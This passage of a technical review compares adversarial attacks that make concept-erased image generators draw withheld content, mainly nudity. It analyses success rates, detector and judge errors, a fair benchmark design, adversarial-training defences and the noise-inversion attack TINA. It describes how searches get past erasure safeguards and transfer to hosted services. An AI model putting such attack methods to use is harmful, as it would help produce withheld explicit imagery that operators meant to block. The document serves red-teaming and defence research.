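The 0.95% comes from replacing the whole prompt with 16 random tokens, which don't describe a person or nudity. For the 14.13%, Chin and colleagues kept the original prompt and inserted random tokens between its words, so the scene and any suggestive wording remained. Ma and colleagues don't say where they put their random characters, but a rate of 38% is hard to explain unless they kept the original text.

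The test sets account for part of the remaining difference between 14.13% and 38.03%. Chin and colleagues' set contains only prompts that ESD had blocked, while 15 of Ma and colleagues' 142 prompts worked without an attack. If those 15 also worked with the random characters, then the random characters succeeded on 39 of the other 127 prompts, or 31%.

That is still twice 14.13%, but extra tries could easily account for the difference. At that rate per try, two tries would succeed on 26% of equally difficult prompts and three on 37%. Ma and colleagues don't report how many tries they made, but their random baseline took 29 minutes per prompt, far longer than generating a few images takes.

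A matched baseline for UnlearnDiffAtk puts random tokens before the prompt and generates as many test images as the search does. Compared with random text, UnlearnDiffAtk's optimiser raised the success rate by 18 percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' test. It raised the rate by 13 points in Ma and colleagues' test, if their baseline had a comparable budget.

### Union scores

A union score counts a prompt as broken if any of several searches broke it. Together, P4D's two variants broke 66.58% of ESD's nudity prompts, compared with 47% to 51% for either one alone. The union is a reasonable figure for a developer who wants to know how many prompts are breakable, but it is misleading when ranked beside results from methods that ran one search per prompt.

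P4D-N broke about 183 of the 361 prompts and P4D-K broke another 57, for a combined success rate of about 66%. If the two searches had succeeded independently, the combined rate would have been 74%. The difference suggests that some prompts are hard for both variants. The combined rate doesn't show that using two variants works better than running one variant twice, because a second run of P4D-N from new random tokens might have added just as many prompts. Chin and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

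To measure the combined success rate of P4D-N and P4D-K, the tester can run P4D-K only on the prompts where P4D-N failed. This gives the same score as running both on every prompt and takes 1.49 searches per prompt on average instead of two. A fair comparison would then give a single search 1.49 times its usual budget.

Taking the union of results across configurations favours Ring-A-Bell in Ma and colleagues' table, because Ring-A-Bell had three configurations and JPA had only one. JPA still leads on ESD, so its advantage per search is probably larger than the table suggests.

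### What similarity scores add

An attack can produce nudity without producing the picture the tester asked for, so papers also report similarity measures. These measures capture different parts of the problem.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses an image classifier to turn each picture into a list of features. The score depends on the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features in each of the two collections:

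$$\mathrm{FID}=\left\|\mu_1-\mu_2\right\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Ma and colleagues calculate FID between each attack's pictures and 1,000 pictures that unprotected Stable Diffusion made from the same prompts with different seeds. They treat a lower FID as better preservation of meaning, but FID doesn't measure whether a picture matches its own prompt. An attack that drew every scene correctly but assigned each one to the wrong prompt would get the same score as an attack that assigned them all correctly.

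FID also depends on sample size. The standard version uses 2,048 features, and 142 pictures are far too few to estimate the features' covariance well, which pushes the score up. The FID of 131 in this test therefore can't be compared directly with the 18 to 26 that Zhang, Chen and colleagues report for ordinary pictures from protected models.

On ESD, random characters had a better FID than P4D (150 against 170), although P4D succeeded on more prompts, so FID clearly doesn't measure attack strength. The table may also contain an error, since it lists an FID of 144.26 for UnlearnDiffAtk on both ESD and SLD-Max.

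CLIP similarity compares individual pictures with a text or a reference picture. A method that selects its prompts by this score, as P4D does, will do well on it. The score also depends on the whole scene, so a picture of a clothed person in the right room and pose can score high even though the safety measure worked.

Perplexity concerns only the text. It measures how badly a language model predicts the prompt's $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$:

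$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the tokens in a prompt. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random tokens can push it into the thousands. A prompt with low perplexity would probably pass a filter for gibberish, but so would an openly explicit request written in good English. Perplexity also depends on the language model, so figures from papers that use different models aren't comparable.

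### How often the detectors are wrong

Chin and colleagues checked by hand every picture their detectors flagged. The table shows the share of flagged pictures that did not contain the withheld content.

| Search on ESD | Nudity | French horns |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random tokens | 31.00% | 96.15% |
| Random tokens inserted | 15.00% | 19.79% |
| P4D-N | 6.70% | 11.18% |
| P4D-K | 4.82% | 11.93% |

Detectors' error rates depend on the attack. Random prompts tend to produce strange pictures, and Chin and colleagues found that detectors make more mistakes on pictures that look little like the originals. The French horn classifier was close to 100% accurate on ordinary photographs, yet nearly all its detections for random prompts were wrong. It was trained on only ten kinds of object, so it may have had no suitable label for a picture containing none of them. High accuracy on photographs therefore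 doesn't guarantee accuracy on adversarial pictures, and uncorrected scores overstate the success of random baselines.

This check finds false alarms but not misses, because nobody looked at the pictures that the detector passed. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on pictures from commercial image generators. Team members labelled about 1,300 pictures, counting only explicit violations as positive. The paper reports each automatic judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and recall (the share of true violations that it flags).

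For DALL·E 3, the set contains 189 pictures, of which people marked 53 as explicit nudity. The rounded rates imply roughly these counts:

| Judge | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 53 | 53 | 28% |
| NudeNet | 6 | 4 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written criteria | 55 | 37 | 29% |
| InternVL2 | 120 | 42 | 63% |

The same pictures could therefore support a rate of 3% or 63%. Gemini, a general model that can read images, comes closest to the total, though only because its false alarms and misses nearly cancel. NudeNet's recall is 8% here, 24% on GPT-Image-2 and 5% on Google's Nano Banana 2. (The paper's text gives a range of 4% to 8% for well-protected services, which its own table doesn't support.)

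These numbers don't apply directly to ESD. The services' own image filters probably remove the most obvious nudity, leaving pictures that are unusually hard for NudeNet. On Leonardo.Ai, where attacks succeeded much more often, NudeNet's recall was 55%. Kharlapenko and colleagues also selected more pictures with high Gemini scores, so the 28% is not the success rate of any attack. On open models, P4D's hand check suggests that NudeNet's nudity flags are mostly right, but its recall there remains unknown, so published nudity rates could be too low.

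The results cast more doubt on violence scores. Q16 flagged every picture that people had marked as graphic violence, but also most of the others. On GPT-Image-2, it must have flagged about 71 of 79 pictures, though only 20 were violent. Zhang et al., Ma et al., and Hsu et al. all use Q16 to detect violence. So many false positives could explain why random characters reached success rates of 83% to 100% on most targets in the JPA paper.

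Human labels are also imperfect because annotators disagree. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity and between 0.24 and 0.38 for hate, violence, suicide and self-injury.

### The near-zero results in RISE

Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that the success rates of earlier attacks, reported at up to about 30% on production systems, fall to near zero under calibrated judging. The judge is only one cause of this drop.

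Rescoring the same outputs with a different judge gives the clearest evidence of how much success rates depend on the judge. The Curiosity attack scored 100% with the detector that had guided its training and 0% with calibrated Gemini. For the team's version of FGPI, another trained prompt writer, the rate fell from 73.3% of prompts to 6.7%. Both tests used an open model behind an adjustable filter.

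For RPG-RT on DALL·E 3, the paper compares 17 of 33 prompts (52%) with 3 of 990 pictures (0.3%). The two figures use different units as well as different judges. Three pictures can come from at most three prompts, so the second rate is at most 9% per prompt. That is still a large fall from 52%, but much smaller than a fall to 0.3%.

In reproductions by Kharlapenko and colleagues, SneakyPrompt and two other attacks had success rates of 92% to 100% on open models. On DALL·E 3, safeguards stopped them, and their success rate was 0% whether the attacks' own judges or people scored the images. Some failures may come from the reproductions, because the team rebuilt several methods without the original code or starting prompts.

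The tests behind the near-zero results included none of the main learnable-token searches discussed here, so they give no new success rates for P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk or JPA on either hosted services or open models. The paper lists P4D and JPA only in its references and doesn't mention UnlearnDiffAtk. The most similar methods tested were SneakyPrompt and the team's own version of JANUS, which failed on DALL·E 3 with substitute starting prompts.

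RISE is also the name of the team's own attack, in which a language model develops reusable strategies for writing prompts. Its best success rate on DALL·E 3 was 24.44% with Gemini as the judge and 13.33% after people checked the pictures Gemini had flagged. Gemini's rate was almost double the human-checked rate, although the team had calibrated Gemini against human labels.

### Three judges and three raters

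Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, score every attack with three automatic judges. Their own method, ADVPIE, uses a language model to rewrite harmless-looking prompts in response to the pictures. An attack succeeds if the prompt passes OpenAI's text filter and at least one of three pictures is harmful. These are the success rates on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large:

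| Attack | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | Google SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVPIE | 57.83% | 45.41% | 1.70% |
| FLIRT | 50.06% | 43.36% | 1.31% |
| ART | 45.08% | 34.42% | 1.58% |
| Groot | 22.24% | 17.71% | 0.47% |

Changing the judge affects ADVPIE's success rate far more than switching from ADVPIE to FLIRT does. SafeSearch mainly covers adult and violent images, while the test has 11 categories of harm, so a low rate under SafeSearch is unsurprising. The ranking of the attacks varies less between judges, although ART and FLIRT swap positions under SafeSearch.

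Gemma 3 both guides ADVPIE's search and judges its results, so ADVPIE's score could be inflated. The comparison with ART shows little sign of this, since ADVPIE leads by 12.8 points under Gemma and 11.0 under LLaVA Guard. It is still safer to use a judge that isn't used in any attack's search.

Three people then rated 220 pairs of prompt and picture for each attack and model. For ADVPIE on the same model, all three raters saw a success in 3.0% of pairs, a majority in 12.0% and at least one rater in 36.5%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Gemma's 57.83%, because the raters judged single pictures and also had to find the prompt harmless. But they show that a human-checked success rate depends on how votes are combined, so the rule needs to be reported with it. ADVPIE's comparison doesn't include a learnable-token attack either.

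### A specification for a fair comparison

The following design would compare how well P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk, JPA and random tokens elicit nudity. It targets models whose text encoders are unchanged, so the comparison is fair to JPA.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Targets | ESD, SLD-Max and a negative prompt, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with one shared set of weights for ESD |
| Prompts | 200 I2P prompts that produce nudity on the unprotected model, with no filtering by target |
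| Placement | Five tokens before the original prompt, for every method |
| Budget | 6,000 denoiser passes per prompt and target, including test pictures, with a common time limit on one type of graphics card |
| Final pictures | Five per prompt, from seeds that neither the selection nor the search has used |
| Detector | One version of NudeNet with four exposed-body-part labels and a fixed threshold, kept out of the search |
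| Baselines | The original prompts with the same five seeds, and random tokens with the full budget |

At 50 denoiser passes per picture, the random baseline can test 120 prompts before it submits its best one. JPA's search hardly uses the denoiser, so it can use its allotted passes to test candidates. The time limit prevents it from running the text encoder indefinitely. A method that reports the union of two searches has to split the same budget between them.

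Every method should choose its final prompt during the search by the same rule, such as a second detector's score on the test pictures. The final table should give the share of pictures that are unsafe and the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture. It should also list separately the prompts that worked before the attack, those on which the attack succeeded, and those that worked only before it. Readers can then calculate any of the success rates in use.

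People should check a sample of the pictures that the detector passed as well as those it flagged. If the detector flags a share $q$ of an attack's pictures, a fraction $a$ of the flagged ones are truly unsafe and a fraction $m$ of the others are too, the corrected rate is

$$r=q\,a+(1-q)\,m .$$

Suppose NudeNet flags 60% of an attack's pictures and 40% of the random baseline's. With the error rates that Chin and colleagues found for P4D-N and for 16 random tokens, $a$, the share of flagged pictures that do contain nudity, is 0.93 for the attack and 0.69 for the baseline. If $m$, the share of unflagged pictures that contain nudity, is 0.10 for both, the corrected rates are 60% and 34%, and the attack's lead grows from 20 points to 26. Each attack therefore needs its own labeled sample. With 100 flagged and 100 unflagged pictures for each of five rows on three targets, people would label up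 to 3,000 pictures, slightly fewer than the ADVPIE study's 3,520 pairs.

Testers should also publish the result for each prompt, identified by its I2P number, which reveals no adversarial text. Against ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk broke nine more of the 142 prompts than P4D did. The published totals would be the same if UnlearnDiffAtk broke nine prompts that P4D missed and P4D broke none that UnlearnDiffAtk missed, or if those counts were 20 and 11. A gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time in the first case and about 15% of the time in the second.

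UnlearnDiffAtk took 26 minutes per prompt on an A6000. At that rate, the four searches would take about 44 days on one card, or less than a week on eight.

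## What a search shows about a safety measure

A successful search proves that at least one prompt makes the protected model draw the withheld content. What else it shows depends on what the developer claimed. SLD and negative prompts don't change the weights, so a success against them shows only that the correction can fail on some prompts. ESD's developers claimed to have removed the concept from the weights, and a success with real tokens is good evidence against that. A success with a free continuous token is somewhat weaker evidence because, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out, textual inversion can learn a vector for an object missing from the training data. Pham and colleagues found, however, that it works much worse for such objects than for familiar ones.

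A successful search is also poor evidence about what ordinary users will see, because they don't write prompts with an optimiser. Chin and colleagues took nudity prompts that had worked on all four of their protected models and tried them on other systems. The prompts worked in 56.14% of cases on SDXL, 30.70% on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL·E 3. Chin and colleagues cite the Midjourney figure as a sign of realistic misuse, but it actually shows that such prompts transfer to other systems. One person with a graphics card can find a prompt and post it, and then anyone can paste it into a text box. The objection that nobody would type such text therefore applies only to accidental exposure. The operator of a hosted service can at least block a prompt once it becomes known, but a developer who has released the weights can't.

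### What a failed search can mean

A failed search is harder to interpret because the concept may be gone, the tester may have stopped too early, or the safety measure may have spoiled the gradient that guides the search. How strongly a failure suggests that the concept is gone depends on how often the search would have found it if it were still there.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a concept is still reachable, and that a search would find a reachable concept 60% of the time. After five independent failures, the probability that the concept is reachable falls to 1%. If the gradient is almost useless and the search would find a reachable concept only 5% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. The developer can't tell which case applies from the success rate alone, so each possible cause needs its own check.

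| Possible reason for the failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The budget was too small | Raise it and see whether the success rate keeps rising |
| The search had a bad target | Run its prompts on the unprotected model |
| The safety measure spoiled the gradient | Search with the measure off, then test with it on |
| The erasure damaged the whole model | Look at its pictures for harmless prompts |
| The concept is gone | Try free continuous tokens as well, though no failed search can prove it |

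An attack may fail because the safety measure damaged the model in general, since a model that draws everything badly will also draw nudity badly. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied ESD to the text encoder instead of the denoiser, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on only 3.52% of nudity prompts. But ordinary pictures also got worse, with an FID of 59.10 compared with 16.70 for the unprotected model, so the low success rate is not good evidence that the erasure worked.

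### Switching off the guidance during the search

Chin and colleagues ran a test with the safety guidance switched off only during the search. It shows how a safety measure can keep the optimiser from finding a weakness. The full results for nudity also cover negative prompts.

| Target | P4D-N, guidance on | P4D-N, guidance off | P4D-K, guidance on | P4D-K, guidance off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 25.67% | 40.98% | 38.69% | 39.11% |
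| SLD-Strong | 34.03% | 50.25% | 37.84% | 42.79% |
| Negative prompt | 25.44% | 27.93% | 20.36% | 32.46% |

All six rates rose, by 0.4 to 16 percentage points. On SLD-Max, P4D-N broke about 31 more of the 204 prompts, too many to be explained by chance, while P4D-K broke only one more. With negative prompts, P4D-K had the larger increase. The size of the effect therefore depends on both the token placement and the safety measure, and Chin and colleagues don't explain why.

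They call the effect information obfuscation and compare it with obfuscated gradients, a problem Athalye and colleagues described for image classifiers in 2018. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph follows the gradient to a small change in the pixels. If a defender rounds every pixel value before classification, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack stalls, although pixel changes that would flip the label still exist. An attacker can find those changes by leaving the rounding out when computing the gradient. PEZ uses a similar trick to get past its projection.

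The parallel is good but not exact, because the classifier attacker approximates the defence, whereas P4D in this setting leaves it out completely. SLD uses the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is also P4D's reference model here. With the guidance off, both predictions in the P4D loss come from the same denoiser, so the search only looks for different text that has the same effect on an unprotected model. This makes the result more striking, since a search that takes the safety measure into account should do at least as well as one that doesn't. When it does worse, the cause is the optimiser, so a low success rate from the search through SLD is not evidence of safety.

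A second check is to test prompts found on one model against another. Of the P4D-N prompts found on ESD, 94.90% also worked on SLD-Max, but part of that success did not depend on the attack. Chin and colleagues' ESD test set has 361 prompts that produce nudity on the unprotected model. SLD-Max blocked only 204 such prompts altogether, so at least 157 of the 361 (43%) must have got past it with no attack. The transfer rate is far above that minimum, but the true baseline may be higher.

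### Putting the attack inside the training loop

Developers can also use a search to improve a safety measure. In adversarial training, each round has an inner search for a prompt $c^*$ that brings the concept back, followed by an update of the weights $\theta$ that makes $c^*$ stop working:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*),\qquad c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\;\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,c').$$

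Here $\ell_{\text{erase}}$ is an erasure loss such as ESD's, and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ is an attack loss such as P4D's. The weights change in every round, so the search has to start again each time. UnlearnDiffAtk takes about 26 minutes per prompt on an A6000. A thousand rounds with one such search each would take 18 days, so adversarial training needs a much faster attack. AdvUnlearn, RACE and RECE do not search for real tokens, so they need no projection, and they take far fewer steps.

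AdvUnlearn, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, puts one continuous token before the concept's name and optimises it for 30 steps with P4D's loss. Each round takes 78.57 seconds on an A6000, so 1,000 rounds take about 22 hours. A fast version uses a single attack step and completes 1,000 rounds in less than three and a half hours.

Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, save time by attacking at one noise level per round. Their method, RACE, skips the tokens and changes the text encoder's output $c$ directly, by at most 0.1 in each element:

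$$\delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.1}\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c+\delta,t)\right\|_2^2 .$$

UnlearnDiffAtk also uses this denoising error. RACE takes ten gradient steps, compared with up to 2,000 for a full UnlearnDiffAtk search. RACE then trains the model to respond to $c+\delta$ as ESD trains it to respond to $c$. Doubling the steps to 20 raised the inner attack's success on nudity only from 96% to 99%, so ten are enough for this attack. Kim and colleagues found that attacks at a single noise level were more successful above timestep 500. Mahajan and colleagues had already found that the same half of the range was more useful for recovering prompts.

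RECE, by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, has no iterative search at all. It starts from UCE. The projections that UCE edits are linear, so a formula gives the embedding $c'$ that best restores the old response to the concept $c$:

$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i\left\|W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\right\|_2^2+\lambda\|c'\|_2^2 .$$

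The sum runs over all the edited matrices. Suppose there were only one, and UCE had halved its response to the concept. Without the penalty in the last term, the best embedding would be twice the original, which restores the response completely. With $\lambda=0.1$, it is only 1.43 times the original. The penalty was included to keep $c'$ small, because erasing a large embedding damaged unrelated pictures.

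RECE then erases $c'$ with UCE's formula and repeats the process. For nudity, Gong and colleagues stop after three rounds because the embeddings from later rounds no longer produced it. The whole process takes 3.4 seconds on an RTX 3090, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE alone and 3,720 seconds for ESD.

The table compares each method with the erasure it builds on, using UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity.

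| Method | Inner attack | Attack steps | Success before and after | FID before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn (from ESD) | One continuous token | 30 per round | 73.24% → 21.13% | 18.18 → 19.34 |
| AdvUnlearn, fast (from ESD) | One continuous token | 1 per round | 73.24% → 28.87% | 18.18 → 19.92 |
| RACE (from ESD) | Change to the encoder's output | 10 per round | 80% → 47% | 18.88 → 25.16 |
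| RECE (from UCE) | Embedding from a formula | 3 solutions in all | 79.58% → 65.49% | 1.82 → 2.82 |

The FID values can't be compared between methods. Gong and colleagues measure the distance to the unprotected model's pictures, which explains their low numbers.

AdvUnlearn has the best result, but adversarial training may not be the main reason. The method also moves the erasure from the denoiser to the text encoder and adds a penalty that protects harmless prompts. Plain ESD on the encoder was even harder to attack, with a 3.52% attack success rate, so much of the robustness may come from editing the encoder, while the penalty preserves image quality. Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't report results for editing the encoder with the penalty but without adversarial training. The clearest measure of the inner search's effect is the comparison between one step and 30, in which the longer search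 stopped 11 more of the 142 prompts and took more than six times as long.

AdvUnlearn's pictures also match their prompts less closely, a loss that its small rise in FID doesn't measure. Its CLIP score, which measures this match, was 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ESD and 0.311 for the unprotected model.

RACE lowers image quality more. Kim and colleagues tried penalising changes to the weights, but this improved the FID only from 25.16 to 24.42 and let UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rise from 47% back to 62%. Erasing three near-synonyms as well barely changed UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate (46%) and worsened the FID to 30.97. RACE also makes the model worse at drawing other objects. After parachutes were erased, a classifier recognised the remaining test classes in 41% of RACE's pictures, compared with 57% of ESD's.

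RACE lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success by only 11 percentage points for violence and 5 for illegal acts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the words used for the concepts. According to CLIP, "nudity" describes the corresponding I2P pictures fairly well, while "violence" and "illegal act" match theirs much less closely. An inner search that stays close to a poorly chosen word will miss most of the content. The word "nudity" may likewise represent male bodies poorly. Gong and colleagues generated 60 pictures from the word alone and found 89 exposed female body parts and one male one. On I2P, RECE cut exposed female body parts from UCE's 37 to 8, but male ones only from 27 to 10.

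### Does robustness carry over to other attacks?

Gong and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and Ring-A-Bell against the same models:

| Target | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 66.20% | 63.38% | 69.72% |
| UCE | 79.58% | 80.28% | 33.10% |
| RECE | 65.49% | 64.79% | 13.38% |

ESD looks safer than UCE under UnlearnDiffAtk but much less safe under Ring-A-Bell. RECE's extra rounds removed more than half of Ring-A-Bell's successes but less than a fifth of the other two attacks' successes. A developer who tested only with Ring-A-Bell would greatly overestimate the improvement.

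Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison in *TINA*. They ran P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk on the same 142 nudity prompts, both with five learnable tokens, 40 iterations and the same learning rate. They also ran Concept Inversion, which learns one free continuous token, and reused the 95 published Ring-A-Bell prompts. Their targets include SalUn, which fine-tunes the weights most closely tied to the concept, and STEREO, a two-stage method by Srivatsan and colleagues that uses adversarial training.

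| Target | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 69.01% | 76.05% | 50.53% | 74.65% |
| UCE | 76.06% | 78.87% | 29.47% | 49.30% |
| RECE | 66.20% | 63.38% | 10.53% | 66.90% |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.31% | 23.24% | 2.11% | 76.76% |
| SalUn | 15.49% | 13.38% | 0.00% | 2.82% |
| STEREO | 24.65% | 25.35% | 8.42% | 16.90% |

A safety measure that resists P4D tends to resist UnlearnDiffAtk about as well. The two attacks' success rates are never more than about seven points apart on these targets, as expected, since both search for real tokens through the same denoiser. Across all of Xiang and colleagues' tests, which also cover Van Gogh's style and a fish, UnlearnDiffAtk did better in 14 comparisons and P4D in four, with three ties. This supports a small advantage for UnlearnDiffAtk, this time with evidence from a team that designed neither attack. However,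 the team used settings from the UnlearnDiffAtk paper, and P4D's own learning rate is ten times as high.

Concept Inversion, however, learns an unconstrained continuous token, and it succeeded slightly more often on AdvUnlearn than on ESD, so AdvUnlearn's training gave no protection against it. It also succeeded on about 25 more prompts against RECE than against UCE, the model RECE is meant to improve. Some of that gap could be due to chance, because Concept Inversion learns only one vector per model.

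AdvUnlearn fails against Concept Inversion even though its own inner attack also adjusts a continuous token. The inner attack takes only 30 steps of size 0.001, whereas Concept Inversion takes 1,000 at a learning rate of 0.005, so the training probably never covers vectors as effective as those Concept Inversion can find. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured a lower rate for Concept Inversion on their own model, 39.44%, and attribute its advantage over text attacks to the larger search space. Xiang and colleagues learned their vector from pictures made with the same 142 prompts on which they tested it, which may have raised their figure. Both teams still found Concept Inversion far stronger than any text search on AdvUnlearn.

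STEREO withstood all four attacks. *SuMa* (2025) also reports that STEREO resists Concept Inversion, though it lowers image quality, and that RACE remains vulnerable. SuMa's method tries to reduce that loss of quality by mapping the target concept onto a similar one, so that a request for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck. The paper claims robustness comparable to STEREO's with less damage to other images. *TRCE* (2025) works in two stages, and the second fine-tunes the early denoising steps, where the latent is noisiest.

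SalUn resisted text attacks and Concept Inversion even better than STEREO did, but in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' test its FID was 33.62, twice that of the unprotected model. A higher FID means worse images, so some of SalUn's robustness may come from damage to the model's general ability to generate images.

A low success rate can also come from an attack that learns the wrong thing. Concept Inversion restored Van Gogh's style in only 8% of the ESD model's pictures because, as Xiang and colleagues observed, the attack tended to produce portraits of the painter. Their text searches recovered the style in 30% and 32% of cases.

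### TINA, a search without text

Xiang and colleagues argue that all these attacks test whether some text still leads to the concept. Their own attack, TINA (text-free inversion attack), leaves the prompt empty and searches for the starting noise instead.

The method relies on a deterministic form of generation called DDIM sampling, in which the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. The tester takes a picture of the erased concept and works backwards, from its latent $z_0$ to the noise $z_T$ that would produce it. With an empty prompt, each step backwards has to satisfy

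$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t),$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are known constants. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. The usual shortcut is to compute the noise prediction from $z_{t-1}$ instead, and the resulting errors add up. If $a_t$ is 1, $b_t$ is 0.5 and the predicted noise is 0.4 times the latent, the shortcut multiplies the latent by 1.2 at each step and the exact solution by 1.25. After ten steps the shortcut gives a value one third too low.

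TINA starts from the shortcut's result and adjusts $z_t$ by gradient descent until the two sides match. It makes 25 adjustments at each of 50 steps (1,250 in total), which takes less denoiser computation than a full UnlearnDiffAtk search. The tester then feeds the final noise into the same erased model, again with an empty prompt.

TINA restored the withheld content in most cases on nearly every model tested. For nudity, it succeeded on 71% to 98% of the pictures across eight erased models, including those trained to resist attacks. For the fish, it stayed close to 70% on models where text searches almost always failed. The main exception was Van Gogh's style on STEREO, at 44%. Xiang and colleagues write that TINA had the highest success rate against every defence, but in their style results UnlearnDiffAtk had a higher rate against two older ones.

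They conclude that current methods cut the link between words and pictures but leave the visual knowledge in place. That is almost certainly true of AdvUnlearn, which changes only the text encoder. It still uses the Stable Diffusion 1.4 denoiser, and anyone with the weights can put the public CLIP encoder back. The conclusion is plausible for ESD too, since ESD's loss trains the prediction for the concept's name and affects the prediction for an empty prompt only as a side effect. A developer can honestly say that such a model blocks many text requests, but not that it has lost the concept.

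TINA's results are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they look. The tester supplies a finished picture and then optimises 16,384 numbers of starting noise, which can hold much of that picture. An accurate inversion might therefore rebuild an image of something the model has never learned to draw. Concept Inversion is more convincing because its single vector of 768 numbers has to work with many prompts and different starting noise, so it can't store one particular picture.

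Xiang and colleagues report that EasyInv, a general method for reconstructing pictures, recovered the fish in only 24% to 34% of cases with an empty prompt, so reconstruction isn't automatic. But a less accurate inversion would do worse whether or not the concept survived. They also found that the noise recovered for four different objects produced clearly separate patterns of activity inside ESD's denoiser. Noise that encoded the pictures themselves could also produce separate patterns, because pictures of the same kind of object have a lot in common.

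TINA poses much less risk of misuse than a text search. It requires control over the starting noise and returns a picture the tester already had, while anyone who copies an adversarial prompt can use it to produce new pictures.

Xiang and colleagues did not run a control on a model that never learned the concept. A possible control was PixArt-XL, a transformer-based image generator on which they also tried TINA, but they switched from the fish to parachutes because PixArt-XL can't draw that fish. Running TINA on PixArt-XL with pictures of the fish would have been a direct test. If TINA rebuilt the fish there too, its successes on erased models would not be evidence that the concept had survived.
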